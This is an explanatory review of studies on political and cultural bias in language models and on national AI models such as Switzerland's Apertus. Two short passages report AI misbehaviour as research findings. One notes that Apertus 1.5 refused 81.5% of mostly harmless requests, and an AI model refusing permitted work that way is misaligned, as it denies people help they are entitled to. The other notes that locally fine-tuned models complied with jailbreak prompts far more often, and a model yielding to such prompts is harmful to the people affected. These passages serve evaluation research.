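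All these models are now out of date, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, in Good Authority, reports that the link with press freedom is just as clear for GPT-5.5. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others, according to *Cross-National Audit* on the study's companion website. This time they dropped every question that a model refused in either language. This hardly affects the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third, probably the most sensitive ones.

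*Memorization Evidence*, on the same website, reports that the newer models also complete more of the state's phrases. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. A match anywhere in the reply counted, so longer replies had more chances to contain one.

The team has no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in this way, according to Good Authority. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, and companies in California seem to have collected the resulting text by accident. This still favours a state. When a model describes the president more kindly in Turkmen than in English, Turkmen speakers get an account closer to the government's view, which may or may not be the view of most Turkmens.

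### What post-training adds

When a developer releases both a base model and the assistant made from it, researchers can compare the two to see what changed in between. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Each model had to say whether country A or country B acted more justifiably.

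The eight countries in the study make 28 pairs, and China is in seven of them. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and also reversed the question by asking which country acted less justifiably. Their main results use only the 31 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answer to the reversed question, as they should if they have a real preference. They ran the study in English, French and Chinese.

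They didn't wait for the model to write an answer, but read off the probability it gave to each letter. The score for China is the natural logarithm of the odds:

score = ln( P(China) / P(other country) )

A score of 0 means no preference, and raising e to the power of the score gives the odds. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which means odds of 0.86 to 1 on China, or a 46% chance of choosing it. The assistant scored +2.91, which is odds of 18.4 to 1, or a 95% chance. The odds therefore rose about 21-fold. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is where the odds ended up.)

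| Chinese model | Score for China: base | Score for China: assistant | Odds on China: base | Odds on China: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it, by between 0.72 and 2.04. The fourth Chinese model, Yi, moved away from China. Bladon and Bent count six of the seven models as moving towards their maker's side, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

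Moving away from China is also different from moving towards one's own country. The assistant from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 for France in English, or odds of about 4 to 1 against France, and +0.45 in French. The paper interprets this as a French model becoming pro-French in its own language, but in the paper's table Google's Gemma scored slightly higher for France in French, at +0.57.

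With only seven pairs, the pattern could be luck. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent get a stronger result (p = 0.032) from a test that accounts for the size of each shift, but Qwen contributes a great deal to that result. They suspect that GLM's "base" model had already had some post-training, so they leave it out of their claims about base models. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

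Some of the scores are also unreliable because they are based on answers the models would rarely have given. Mistral's assistant gave A and B a combined probability of only 9% in English, and its base model gave them 0.04%. All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and much larger ones may behave differently.

The measured bias also depends on whether the models have to choose a letter straight away. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen explain its reasoning first, its score for China fell to +0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. The letters it wrote were split almost evenly between China and the other country, because it tended to choose B whichever country B stood for. A user who asked Qwen about an airspace dispute would have noticed much less bias than you would expect from odds of 18 to 1.

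Still, Qwen's preference held across three rephrasings of the question, so it does not look like an accident of wording. An instruction to be neutral weakened the preference but did not remove it. It was as strong in trade and border disputes as on politically charged subjects such as sovereignty. It also extended to invented countries, where Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. A list of forbidden topics wouldn't produce that result, so the legal rules on content are at most part of the explanation.

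Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training caused the shift, or whether anyone intended it. They point out that training a model to be helpful or harmless could, as a side effect, change how it treats countries.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Waight and colleagues set out to show that training data can give a model a political slant. Bladon and Bent's title denies this, but the two studies' findings are compatible. Bladon and Bent compare models that share the same pretraining, so the differences they find must arise after it. In their Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues gave every version the same post-training, so the differences must come from pretraining. Each study shows that one stage can matter, without ruling out the other.

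The studies also used different kinds of questions. Waight and colleagues asked for descriptions of real leaders and institutions, which state media cover extensively. Bladon and Bent avoided Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and used imaginary incidents, which have no press coverage. A base model could have learned an official account of the Communist Party and still not favor either side when asked who was at fault in a made-up naval collision.

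A base model may also have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. A question without context does little to indicate whether the answer should resemble official or dissident writing. Post-training teaches the model to answer in one consistent voice, which may bring out leanings it learned earlier. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out.

Bladon and Bent's own figures give some support for an effect of pretraining. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If both directions were equally likely, all seven would lean the same way less than 2% of the time. The difference between languages would be expected if Chinese text carries a more favourable view of China. But Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the wording itself may have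 suggested a pro-Chinese answer.

Pretraining seems to give models from every country some of the slant in each language's text, and post-training seems able to strengthen, weaken or override it. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of questions. American companies collect Chinese state media too, so exposure to it can't easily explain a gap that large. Post-training is a likelier cause, although the two companies' pretraining data also differ.

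### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often save money in post-training by using answers that another company's model has written. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers openly trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and many other developers have reused those examples. If such answers express opinions, the new model may learn those opinions along with the facts and the style. This could explain why Chinese models share the skew of American ones. But when Waight and colleagues used a filtered version of the Alpaca examples for the English post-training of their Llama models, the models kept their pro-government slant.

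A model trained on another model's output doesn't always adopt its values. Albergotti's report on censorship describes a model that learned from a DeepSeek model's output but, unlike the DeepSeek model, acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs. Whoever selects the output for training can remove answers they don't want.

Other cases are allegations. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on output from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of something similar in February 2026. Even if both companies are right, training on the reasoning or code a model produces doesn't necessarily transfer its views on social issues such as divorce.

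The similarity between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of copying, since shared English web text would produce it too. The two explanations are also becoming harder to tell apart. People have been posting chatbots' answers online since late 2022, so a developer who never uses a rival's product will still collect some of its output in pretraining data.

### Who rates the answers, and by whose rules

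Annotators can have a large effect on a model even if their preferences are slight. In the usual method, a developer uses their choices to train a scoring program. The difference in score between two answers, r, is the log-odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its starting point. If that training runs to its optimum, the result is

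log-odds after training = log-odds before training + r/β

If annotators preferred the answer favouring China 57.6% of the time, r would be ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.306. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds would rise by 3.06, the size of Qwen's shift. Even this slight preference would be enough to produce the shift if training reached the optimum. Real training rarely does, and nothing shows that Alibaba's annotators had this preference.

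Many annotators live outside the developer's country. OpenAI surveyed the contractors it used when it applied this method to GPT-3 (Ouyang and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Yet Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models of that period expressed opinions closest to those of liberal, well-off and well-educated Americans. This suggests that annotators don't simply pass on their national values, although the study compared the models only with American groups.

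OpenAI's selection of annotators may explain this. The company screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, and it gave annotators written instructions. A Filipino contractor who passes such a test and follows the instructions is largely applying the company's judgement. Moving the work to another country, including the company's own, may therefore change little unless the instructions change too.

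Those instructions reflect particular ideas of what is harmful. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, as quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, says that the company designed and tested most of its safety measures "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view", and that most of the model's alignment data was in English. A national developer that starts from an American assistant inherits these decisions. A developer that starts from a base model can avoid them, but may bring them back by using English examples that an American model wrote.

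Some results of safety training may match no country's values. Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether it is justifiable to take bribes, cheat on taxes, dodge fares or claim benefits one isn't entitled to. In nearly every language, the model condemned all four more strongly than people in most countries do. The researchers didn't test why, but a model trained never to encourage wrongdoing would probably answer this way. Such answers would represent Americans as poorly as anyone else, since Americans also think fare-dodging is occasionally excusable.

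### Why the same model differs between languages

The language of a question affects which parts of the training text most influence the answer. In training, Chinese words mostly appeared next to other Chinese words, so a Chinese question makes continuations learned from Chinese text more likely. The Llama experiment supports this, since training on the Chinese government's scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It affected answers in Japanese more than those in Korean, and Japanese shares more written characters with Chinese. Answers in English also changed, as one would expect if a model's languages share weights.

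The language used to describe a situation can affect a model's answer more than the language of the question. Bladon and Bent tested this by mixing languages within a prompt. Mistral's assistant scored −3.02 for China when the whole prompt was in English. The score rose to −0.03 when only the scenario was in Chinese, and to −1.09 when only the question was. A bilingual user who pastes in a Chinese news report and asks about it in English may therefore get much the same slant as someone writing entirely in Chinese.

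*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models from five countries, including the United States and China, wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages in favour, passages against and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the passages in favour from those against, and used it to measure whether the neutral passages leaned towards either side.

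Of the systematic variation in these "neutral points", 62% was associated with the language, 26% with the topic alone and 12% with the model. Switching from an American model to a Chinese one would therefore usually change the lean less than switching from English to Thai. All the models also shifted in broadly similar ways from language to language, so the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61).

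But the patterned part was only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic, mostly in their wording. Language as a whole thus accounts for about 7% of the total. The method would also miss some differences. If a model's arguments for and against immigration both became harsher in Japanese, its neutral passages could become harsher too and still fall halfway between them.

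All the models received the same phrases, which Claude had translated, so some of the shared pattern may come from the translations. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much wording could matter by comparing near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". On their scale, changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, changing the language by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Language seems to have its own effect, but the translator's choice of words could account for a good part of what looks like culture.

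If a model's answers in a language reflected its speakers' values, the differences between languages should match the differences between their speakers in surveys. Amayuelas and colleagues compared their results with the World Values Survey and found no reliable match on any of 11 topics, though with only 16 languages, the test could have missed a moderate match. The pairs of languages with the most similar answers were also culturally unlikely: Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, and Hindi and Swahili.

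Vicario and colleagues had a better chance of finding a match, because they used the survey's questions as interviewers had worded them in each country. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, GPT-4o-mini's answers varied much less across countries than people's do, and in every language they clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. One passage in the paper contradicts this by calling the model stricter than people outside WEIRD countries. People in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these things, so answers close to theirs should be more lenient.

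Besides erasing real differences between nations, the model produced some that don't exist. People almost everywhere say that political violence is hardly ever justifiable, but the model's answers about it varied widely between languages and were generally more permissive.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking in a country's own language usually brings a model's answers somewhat closer to those of the country's public. But text in a language poorly represents the people who speak it. Some of it is translated, some comes from governments, and people who write a lot online differ from those who don't. Many languages are also spoken in several countries. Chileans and Bolivians who ask GPT-4o-mini the same survey question in Spanish will get the same range of answers unless they say where they live, however much the two publics disagree.

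## Do models built for a nation serve it better than foreign ones?

A government that dislikes how foreign models answer its citizens can pay for a national model or instruct a foreign one to reflect local opinion. Researchers have tested both, but they have more often measured what a model knows about a country than whether it shares the country's values.

### Citizenship tests and school exams

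Chae and colleagues compared ten models on multiple-choice questions in six languages. The questions came mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams, and covered history, geography, customs and popular culture, with some general science and mathematics. Two of the models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3, were from American companies, and the other eight were from China, France, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden.

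| Language of questions | National model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% | 45.9% |
| French | Mistral 123B (Mistral AI) | 95.2% | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% | 37.9% |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B (SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% | 62.4% |

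Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language, and it did so narrowly. If the test had 109 questions, as the percentages suggest, the lead was four questions. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark on which Alibaba reports its models' scores. Alibaba's 7-billion-weight model scored exactly the same as its 72-billion-weight model, which would make sense if the company had trained both with such exams in mind.

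HyperClovaX was far behind GPT-4o in Korean but well ahead of the large French and Chinese models, which scored 57.2% and 55.9%. Naver's work on Korean therefore seems to have helped, though not enough to make up for GPT-4o's general strength.

The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller than the leading models, so it is fairer to compare them with Llama 3 8B, the model both were built from. Despite further training on local text, both scored slightly lower than Llama, by about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian. The Nordic model's developer is based in Sweden, but there was no Swedish test, so the model's result is only weak evidence of how well it serves that country.

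Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Some answers gave advice on etiquette and taboos, and others continued a passage from a well-known novel. GPT-4o scored 4.8 for how well its advice fitted Korean norms, and HyperClovaX scored 4.3. HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for the novels, and GPT-4o scored 4.3. The scores for the novels look like averages of three people's ratings, so a single point from one rater may explain HyperClovaX's lead. The gap for advice in Norwegian is less likely to be due to chance, since the Nordic model scored 1.8 and GPT-4o scored 5.0.

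The national models also tended to be less safe. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 "jailbreaks", texts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Llama 3 8B complied about 16% of the time. The Thai and Nordic models complied two to three times as often, probably because further training had weakened Meta's safeguards.

All this evidence is about knowledge and competence rather than values. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since.

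### Switzerland's charter

Switzerland's Apertus is a newer national model, and outsiders can examine it unusually closely because its developers publish their data, code and guiding principles. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS trained two versions from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and released them in September 2025. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, said the aim was for answers to "align with the principles of Swiss democracy", according to USI's *Apertus*.

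Those principles are in the Swiss AI Charter. The project team wrote it themselves, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism, according to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025). Under its eleven articles, the model should give accurate answers, reason soundly, treat people courteously, prevent harm, respect privacy, be honest about being an AI and support fair group decisions, and humans must always keep ultimate control. An American or Korean company could adopt nearly all of these articles unchanged.

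To find out whether the Swiss agreed, the team surveyed 163 residents recruited through a university laboratory and the research recruitment website Prolific. The results include only the 88% or so who passed an attention check. Each person read every article and said how far chatbots should follow it. Agreement averaged about 91%, or 97.3% when neutral answers were excluded. With those answers excluded, the least popular article, on not giving advice that requires a professional licence, had 92.6% agreement.

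The team concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The survey shows that these residents accept it, but the team did not survey people in any other country, most of whom would presumably also want chatbots to be accurate and harmless. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first and ranked collective decision-making and long-term thinking relatively low. Yet collective decision-making is one of the Swiss traditions the team had set out to build into the charter.

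The charter entered the first version of Apertus through a second language model, which acted as a judge. For prompts on controversial topics, the judge received the full charter and rated each possible answer from 1 to 9. The team then calculated

score = Σ k · P(k), for k from 1 to 9

where P(k) is the probability that the judge gave to rating k. If it put 60% on 8 and 40% on 7, the answer scored 7.6. After comparing the five best answers in pairs, the team trained Apertus to favour the kinds of answer that ranked highest.

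Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, judged which answers complied with a Swiss charter. To check its scores, the team had the same model make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it applies the charter as Swiss people would. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, confirms in a presentation that people gave no direct feedback on Apertus's behaviour, and describes the judges as "strong open-weight AI models" (Schlag, 2026).

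*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes a new way of using the charter. A later Qwen model compares an answer with the charter and writes advice on how to improve the answer. The developers work out how probable each word of the answer would have been if Apertus had seen that advice, and train Apertus towards those probabilities. They also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. It then complied better with the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% using Qwen's advice, but its mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so they chose Qwen.

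Only the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 went through this training. The developers skipped it for the larger version because early trials had made that model worse at mathematics, a problem they later traced to a configuration error. The larger version still scored higher on their test of compliance with the charter, with 72.2% compared to 66.7% for the smaller one.

Most of the improvement in both versions came from an earlier stage, in which Qwen models judged answers on general qualities such as helpfulness, without using the charter. That stage raised compliance by more than 21 points in each version, while the charter training added 9.9 points to the smaller one. The charter therefore probably describes what makes an assistant good in general more than anything specifically Swiss.

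Apertus has no clear lead in knowledge of Switzerland either. On SwitzerlandQA, the team's own test of regional knowledge in English and the four national languages, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8%. Google's Gemma 4 scored 77.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 74.3%, although both are less than half the size of that Apertus model.

Apertus's Swiss focus does seem to help. OLMo 3.1, an American model that is also fully open, beat Apertus by 80.1% to 76.5% on a widely used general knowledge test, but scored only 61.4% on SwitzerlandQA. Apertus trailed Gemma by 14 points on the general test but by only 8 on the Swiss one. A national model can therefore do better on questions about its own country than its general ability would suggest, and still do worse than the best foreign models.

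### What "built here" means on foreign weights

Apertus is unusual in having been trained from scratch. The developers of Typhoon, the Nordic model and YandexGPT 5 Pro started with weights from Meta or Alibaba, which saved them most of the cost of pretraining. For these models, "built here" means that a local team chose the additional text and examples. The foreign company had already chosen the text that gave the model most of its knowledge, and had sometimes also decided what counts as a good answer.

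In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how far later local training can change a model. They used versions of Llama 2 7B further trained in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. They asked each model to answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, sex, age, education or income, and compared the spread of its answers with that of real people's answers.

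Accuracy improved on average for all six languages, but only slightly. For Arabic, the average improvement was about 1.6% of the original score. Morocco gained 3.4% and Egypt 0.9%, while Jordan lost 1.2%. These uneven results are perhaps unsurprising, because the developers used the same Arabic text for every Arab country, and that text can't make a model more Jordanian and more Moroccan at once. Llama 2 is an old model, and the test measured imitation, so further training might affect a newer model's default answers more.

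Training a model from scratch in the national language doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local values. Naous and colleagues (2024), cited by Chae and colleagues, found that even models trained only on Arabic text showed Western biases. A developer who wants a model to reflect local life therefore has to consider what the training text is about and who wrote it, as well as its language.

### Telling a foreign model whom to imitate

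Changing a foreign model's instructions is cheaper than retraining it. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict a country's answers, the average distance from the real answers fell by 0.073, about a fifth. This worked better for GPT-5.4 than giving it a persona.

The improvement was largest on questions about religion and science, at 0.187, and the models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how far Indians trust their institutions and failed to reproduce the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Naming the country also helped more for Jordan, Egypt, India and China than for Britain, Canada or the United States. The models evidently reproduce broad differences, such as Jordanians being more religious than Britons, better than finer ones.

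Wedgwood and colleagues also ran the same test on three small local models: Jais 2 for Arabic, YandexGPT 5 Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When asked to predict their home public's answers, none improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Home public | Local model | Its improvement | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Jais 2 8B | −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
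| Russia | YandexGPT 5 Lite 8B | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| India (in Hindi) | Airavata | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 |

These figures measure how much closer each model moved to the public's answers from its own starting point, which was its answer in English with no country mentioned. A local model that already answered like its home public would have little room to improve, and could end up closer to that public than GPT-5.4 despite a lower score. The comparison therefore shows that the local models respond less to this instruction, but not that they are further from their publics. YandexGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 when both had to answer as a Russian, at 0.020 against 0.012.

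Asking a model to answer as people from a particular country can also fail completely. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B in English to answer as people in Jordan and choose between freedom and security. It put 100% on freedom, although 90% of Jordanians choose security. When they asked in Arabic, it put 79% on security. They also asked GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, how much Iraqis and Americans trust their families. More than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say "completely", but the model put the figure at around 40% for both. Across 59 countries, the nine models they tested were generally more accurate for richer countries, so this kind of prompting is least reliable for some of the publics that the models' default answers already fit worst.

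### Adding survey data

A country's name gives a model only a rough idea of the people who live there. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of giving it more detail. The researchers use some of a real World Values Survey respondent's answers to write a short description of that person's values, and repeat this for many respondents. A model then answers other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers average the results. To imitate Ghana, for example, they use descriptions of many actual Ghanaians instead of one "typical" Ghanaian.

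They tried this with 12 models and 10 countries, most of which they chose because their people hold unusual combinations of values. In most cases, it predicted a country's average answers better than naming the country or describing people by age, sex and education. The gains were largest for countries the models had previously predicted badly, such as Ghana. Much of the benefit came from the first few personas, so the method doesn't have to be very expensive.

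The imitated populations were still too uniform. When Abels and colleagues drew 2,000 answers from a model that had been told only the country, many were identical, while real people in that country disagreed widely. Giving the model descriptions of real people increased the variety, but the answers remained much less varied than real people's.

They corrected for this with a formula. If p is the model's probability for an option and r is the option's number on the scale, the new probability q is

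q ∝ p^(1/T) · e^(βr)

A T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β then adjusts them to keep the average the same. For example, suppose a model gives 1%, 81% and 18% to options 1, 2 and 3 of a question, for an average of 2.17. Setting T to 2 without the adjustment gives about 7%, 63% and 30%, which raises the average to 2.23. With the adjustment, the split is about 9%, 65% and 26%, and the average stays at 2.17.

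Abels and colleagues chose T based on how much real people disagreed on other questions, and the corrected spreads came much closer to the human ones. But the formula only adds disagreement. It doesn't fix the model's average when that is wrong, and it can't show which Ghanaians disagree or why.

Jian and colleagues tested another way to use survey data and compared it with further training in the local language. Before each question, they told the model how the group it was imitating had answered three related survey questions. Accuracy usually rose, and it became more even across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the variation between countries (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell by almost half, from 0.049 to 0.026.

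Survey data's apparent advantage over further training comes from newer models, on which Jian and colleagues did not try training in a local language. They tested that training only on Llama 2 7B, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Llama 2 7B was also the main model whose accuracy did not improve with survey data. Further training did help it a little, though the two tests used slightly different versions of the model.

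Both methods also require a recent survey of the country, and a small nation that lacks good training data may lack good survey data too. Abels and colleagues warn against replacing public consultation with imitated answers.

Better predictions also don't settle how a chatbot should treat its users. An operator who gives a foreign model accurate data on what Jordanians think about divorce still has to decide whether the model's advice to a Jordanian woman should follow those opinions. It would also be odd for a chatbot to imitate the range of Jordanian opinion by randomly giving some users strict advice and others lenient advice.

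Steering at least makes this decision visible and easy to reverse, and an operator can use different instructions for different groups of users. By contrast, the Apertus team had to choose its principles before training and would have to retrain the model to change them.

### The case for national models

The evidence doesn't show that national models reflect their people's values better than foreign ones do. Language and control are stronger arguments for national models, and they apply even if national and foreign models give the same advice about divorce.

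Companies have little commercial reason to make a chatbot good at Romansh, a Swiss national language with fewer than 100,000 speakers. The Apertus team trained its model on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of the training data is not in English, according to Swisscom (2025). This helps people whose language a foreign developer might ignore, whatever values the model expresses.

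Local training can make a model much better at a language, but it does not do so reliably, according to ratings that Chae and colleagues collected. Thai speakers gave Llama 3 8B the lowest possible score, 1.0, for the fluency of its advice in Thai. Typhoon, which SCBX built from that model, scored 3.0. Its Thai was now usable, even though its exam results had not improved. But Alibaba's small Qwen2 model scored 3.5 in Thai without being built for Thailand, and the Nordic model wrote worse Norwegian than the Llama model it came from.

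A national model also doesn't have to be trained only on the national language. Xu and colleagues report that suppressing what Apertus had learned from larger related languages made its translations of Galician and Afrikaans worse, while suppressing what it had learned from the smaller languages had almost no effect on the larger ones. A developer who trained only on a small language to keep out foreign influence might therefore end up with a model that is worse in that language.

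How much control a country gains by building its own model depends on which foreign model it would otherwise use. If its citizens rely on a chatbot that runs on an American company's servers, the company can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. A government can instead download the weights of Qwen or Gemma and run them on its own computers, which keeps its citizens' data in the country and means nobody can take the model away. With the weights alone, though, the government can't find out what text the model learned from or rebuild it with different choices.

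Apertus's openness does make that possible. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) explains that the Swiss developers trained the model from scratch because this was the only way to keep control of an important technology and respect the rights of people whose data they used. They also wanted to let poorer countries and institutions reuse parts of their work. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents Apertus as an alternative to AI that companies control.

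Who builds the model may matter to the public too. In a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for the EPFL AI Center, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 42% trusted the Swiss authorities. But people can trust a university to develop AI responsibly without wanting it to speak for them. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argues that publishing the data and methods exposes political questions, such as who decides which data is representative, but can't settle them. Openness does give citizens something specific to object to. For example, anyone in Switzerland can read the charter and learn that a Chinese model applied it.

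These benefits come with lower quality. Some early users called Apertus "unusable" (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). By September 2026 it had passed four million downloads and was catching up with its rivals, but it was still weak on important tasks. It has also become very cautious. On a test of mostly harmless requests that sound harmful, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 3.6% of them before its final stages of training and 81.5% afterwards, although some of those refusals were reasonable.

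Many people will keep using whichever chatbot works best. In the EPFL AI Center's survey, shortly after Apertus came out, ChatGPT was the most widely used AI tool, at 70%. So even a country with its own model has reason to care how foreign models treat its languages and people.

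## Does a nation have values that one model could represent?

When the Apertus team set out to write shared Swiss values into a charter, it assumed that Swiss people agree on some values, and perhaps that they differ from foreigners on them. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far this is true of any nation. The two sides often summarise the same surveys differently.

### How much people differ within a country

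Suppose researchers ask people in many countries how much they value tradition. The variance of all the answers, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, has two parts. The variance between countries comes from differences between national averages, and the variance within countries comes from differences among people in the same country. If people in each country agreed completely but the countries differed, all the variance would be between countries.

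Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three large datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explained, on average, only 2–12% of the variance in values between individuals. People in more than 50 countries ranked kindness to those close to them, concern for everyone's welfare and independent thinking near the top, and power and tradition near the bottom.

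Fischer and Schwartz considered whether the surveys had missed national differences. A fairly devout woman in a very devout country might call herself untraditional because she compares herself with her neighbours. People in some countries also choose the ends of a rating scale more often than people in others. Neither effect explained the results. Only conformity values showed a pattern that might indicate a national culture.

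*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reached a similar conclusion from 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. Country accounted for 16–21% of the variance on four of his dimensions, leaving about 80% within countries. Occupation, divided into just seven categories such as clerk, student and top manager, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work-related values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Many researchers use Hofstede's national scores to test language models, but Hofstede reported that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in his survey answers.

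Taras and colleagues used the average scores of whole samples, such as a group of managers in one country. The 80% figure therefore describes how much such groups differ within a country, and isn't directly comparable with the figures for individuals. They also found that groupings by economic freedom, corruption or crime mostly fitted the data better than countries did. This suggests that people in different rich, free countries resemble each other. It doesn't show that countries are unimportant, because economic freedom, corruption and crime are themselves characteristics of countries.

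In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so the variance between individuals is the wrong thing to measure. When they averaged people's World Values Survey answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between nations. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and social groups explained very little beyond what nations already explained. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that keeps its subcultures in orbit around a common centre.

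Averaging can change the result this much without anyone's answers changing. Let B be the variance between nations, T the variance between towns in the same nation, and W the variance between people in the same town. The nation's share of the variance is

B / (B + T + W) among individuals

B / (B + T + W/n) among town averages, with n people surveyed in each town

Suppose 10% of the variance in individuals' values is between nations, 2% is between towns in the same nation, and 88% is between people in the same town. If a survey covers 100 people in each town, nations account for 78% of the variance among town averages, because averaging mostly cancels out the differences between neighbours.

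Akaliyski and colleagues see averaging as a way to remove random noise and reveal the underlying culture. Averaging does remove some noise, such as the effect of a misread question or a bad mood on the day of the interview. But it also hides the beliefs of a religious man in a mostly secular town, and those aren't noise. A historian comparing Sweden with Egypt may reasonably ignore him, but a chatbot developer has less justification for doing so, because the man might use the chatbot.

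### Two countries that mostly overlap

Nationality can explain only a small share of the variance between individuals even when the difference between national averages is large and stable. For example, on an index of attitudes to divorce from 0 (strict) to 100 (lenient), country A might average 45 and country B 55. In both, the answers would form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

The variance within each country is 15², or 225. Each country's average is 5 points from the midpoint between them, so the variance between countries is 5², or 25. Country therefore accounts for 25 of the total variance of 250, or 10%, within the range Fischer and Schwartz found.

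The national difference is still real. If a pollster interviewed 1,000 people in each country, chance would usually change the gap by less than a point, so nearly every poll would find B more lenient by about ten points. Akaliyski and colleagues would be right that the two countries have different central tendencies.

But the two curves overlap by about 74%. If you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the stricter country would be the more lenient one about a third of the time. And 37% of the people in A are closer to B's average than to their own country's. Fischer and Schwartz would be right that you can infer little about a person from their country.

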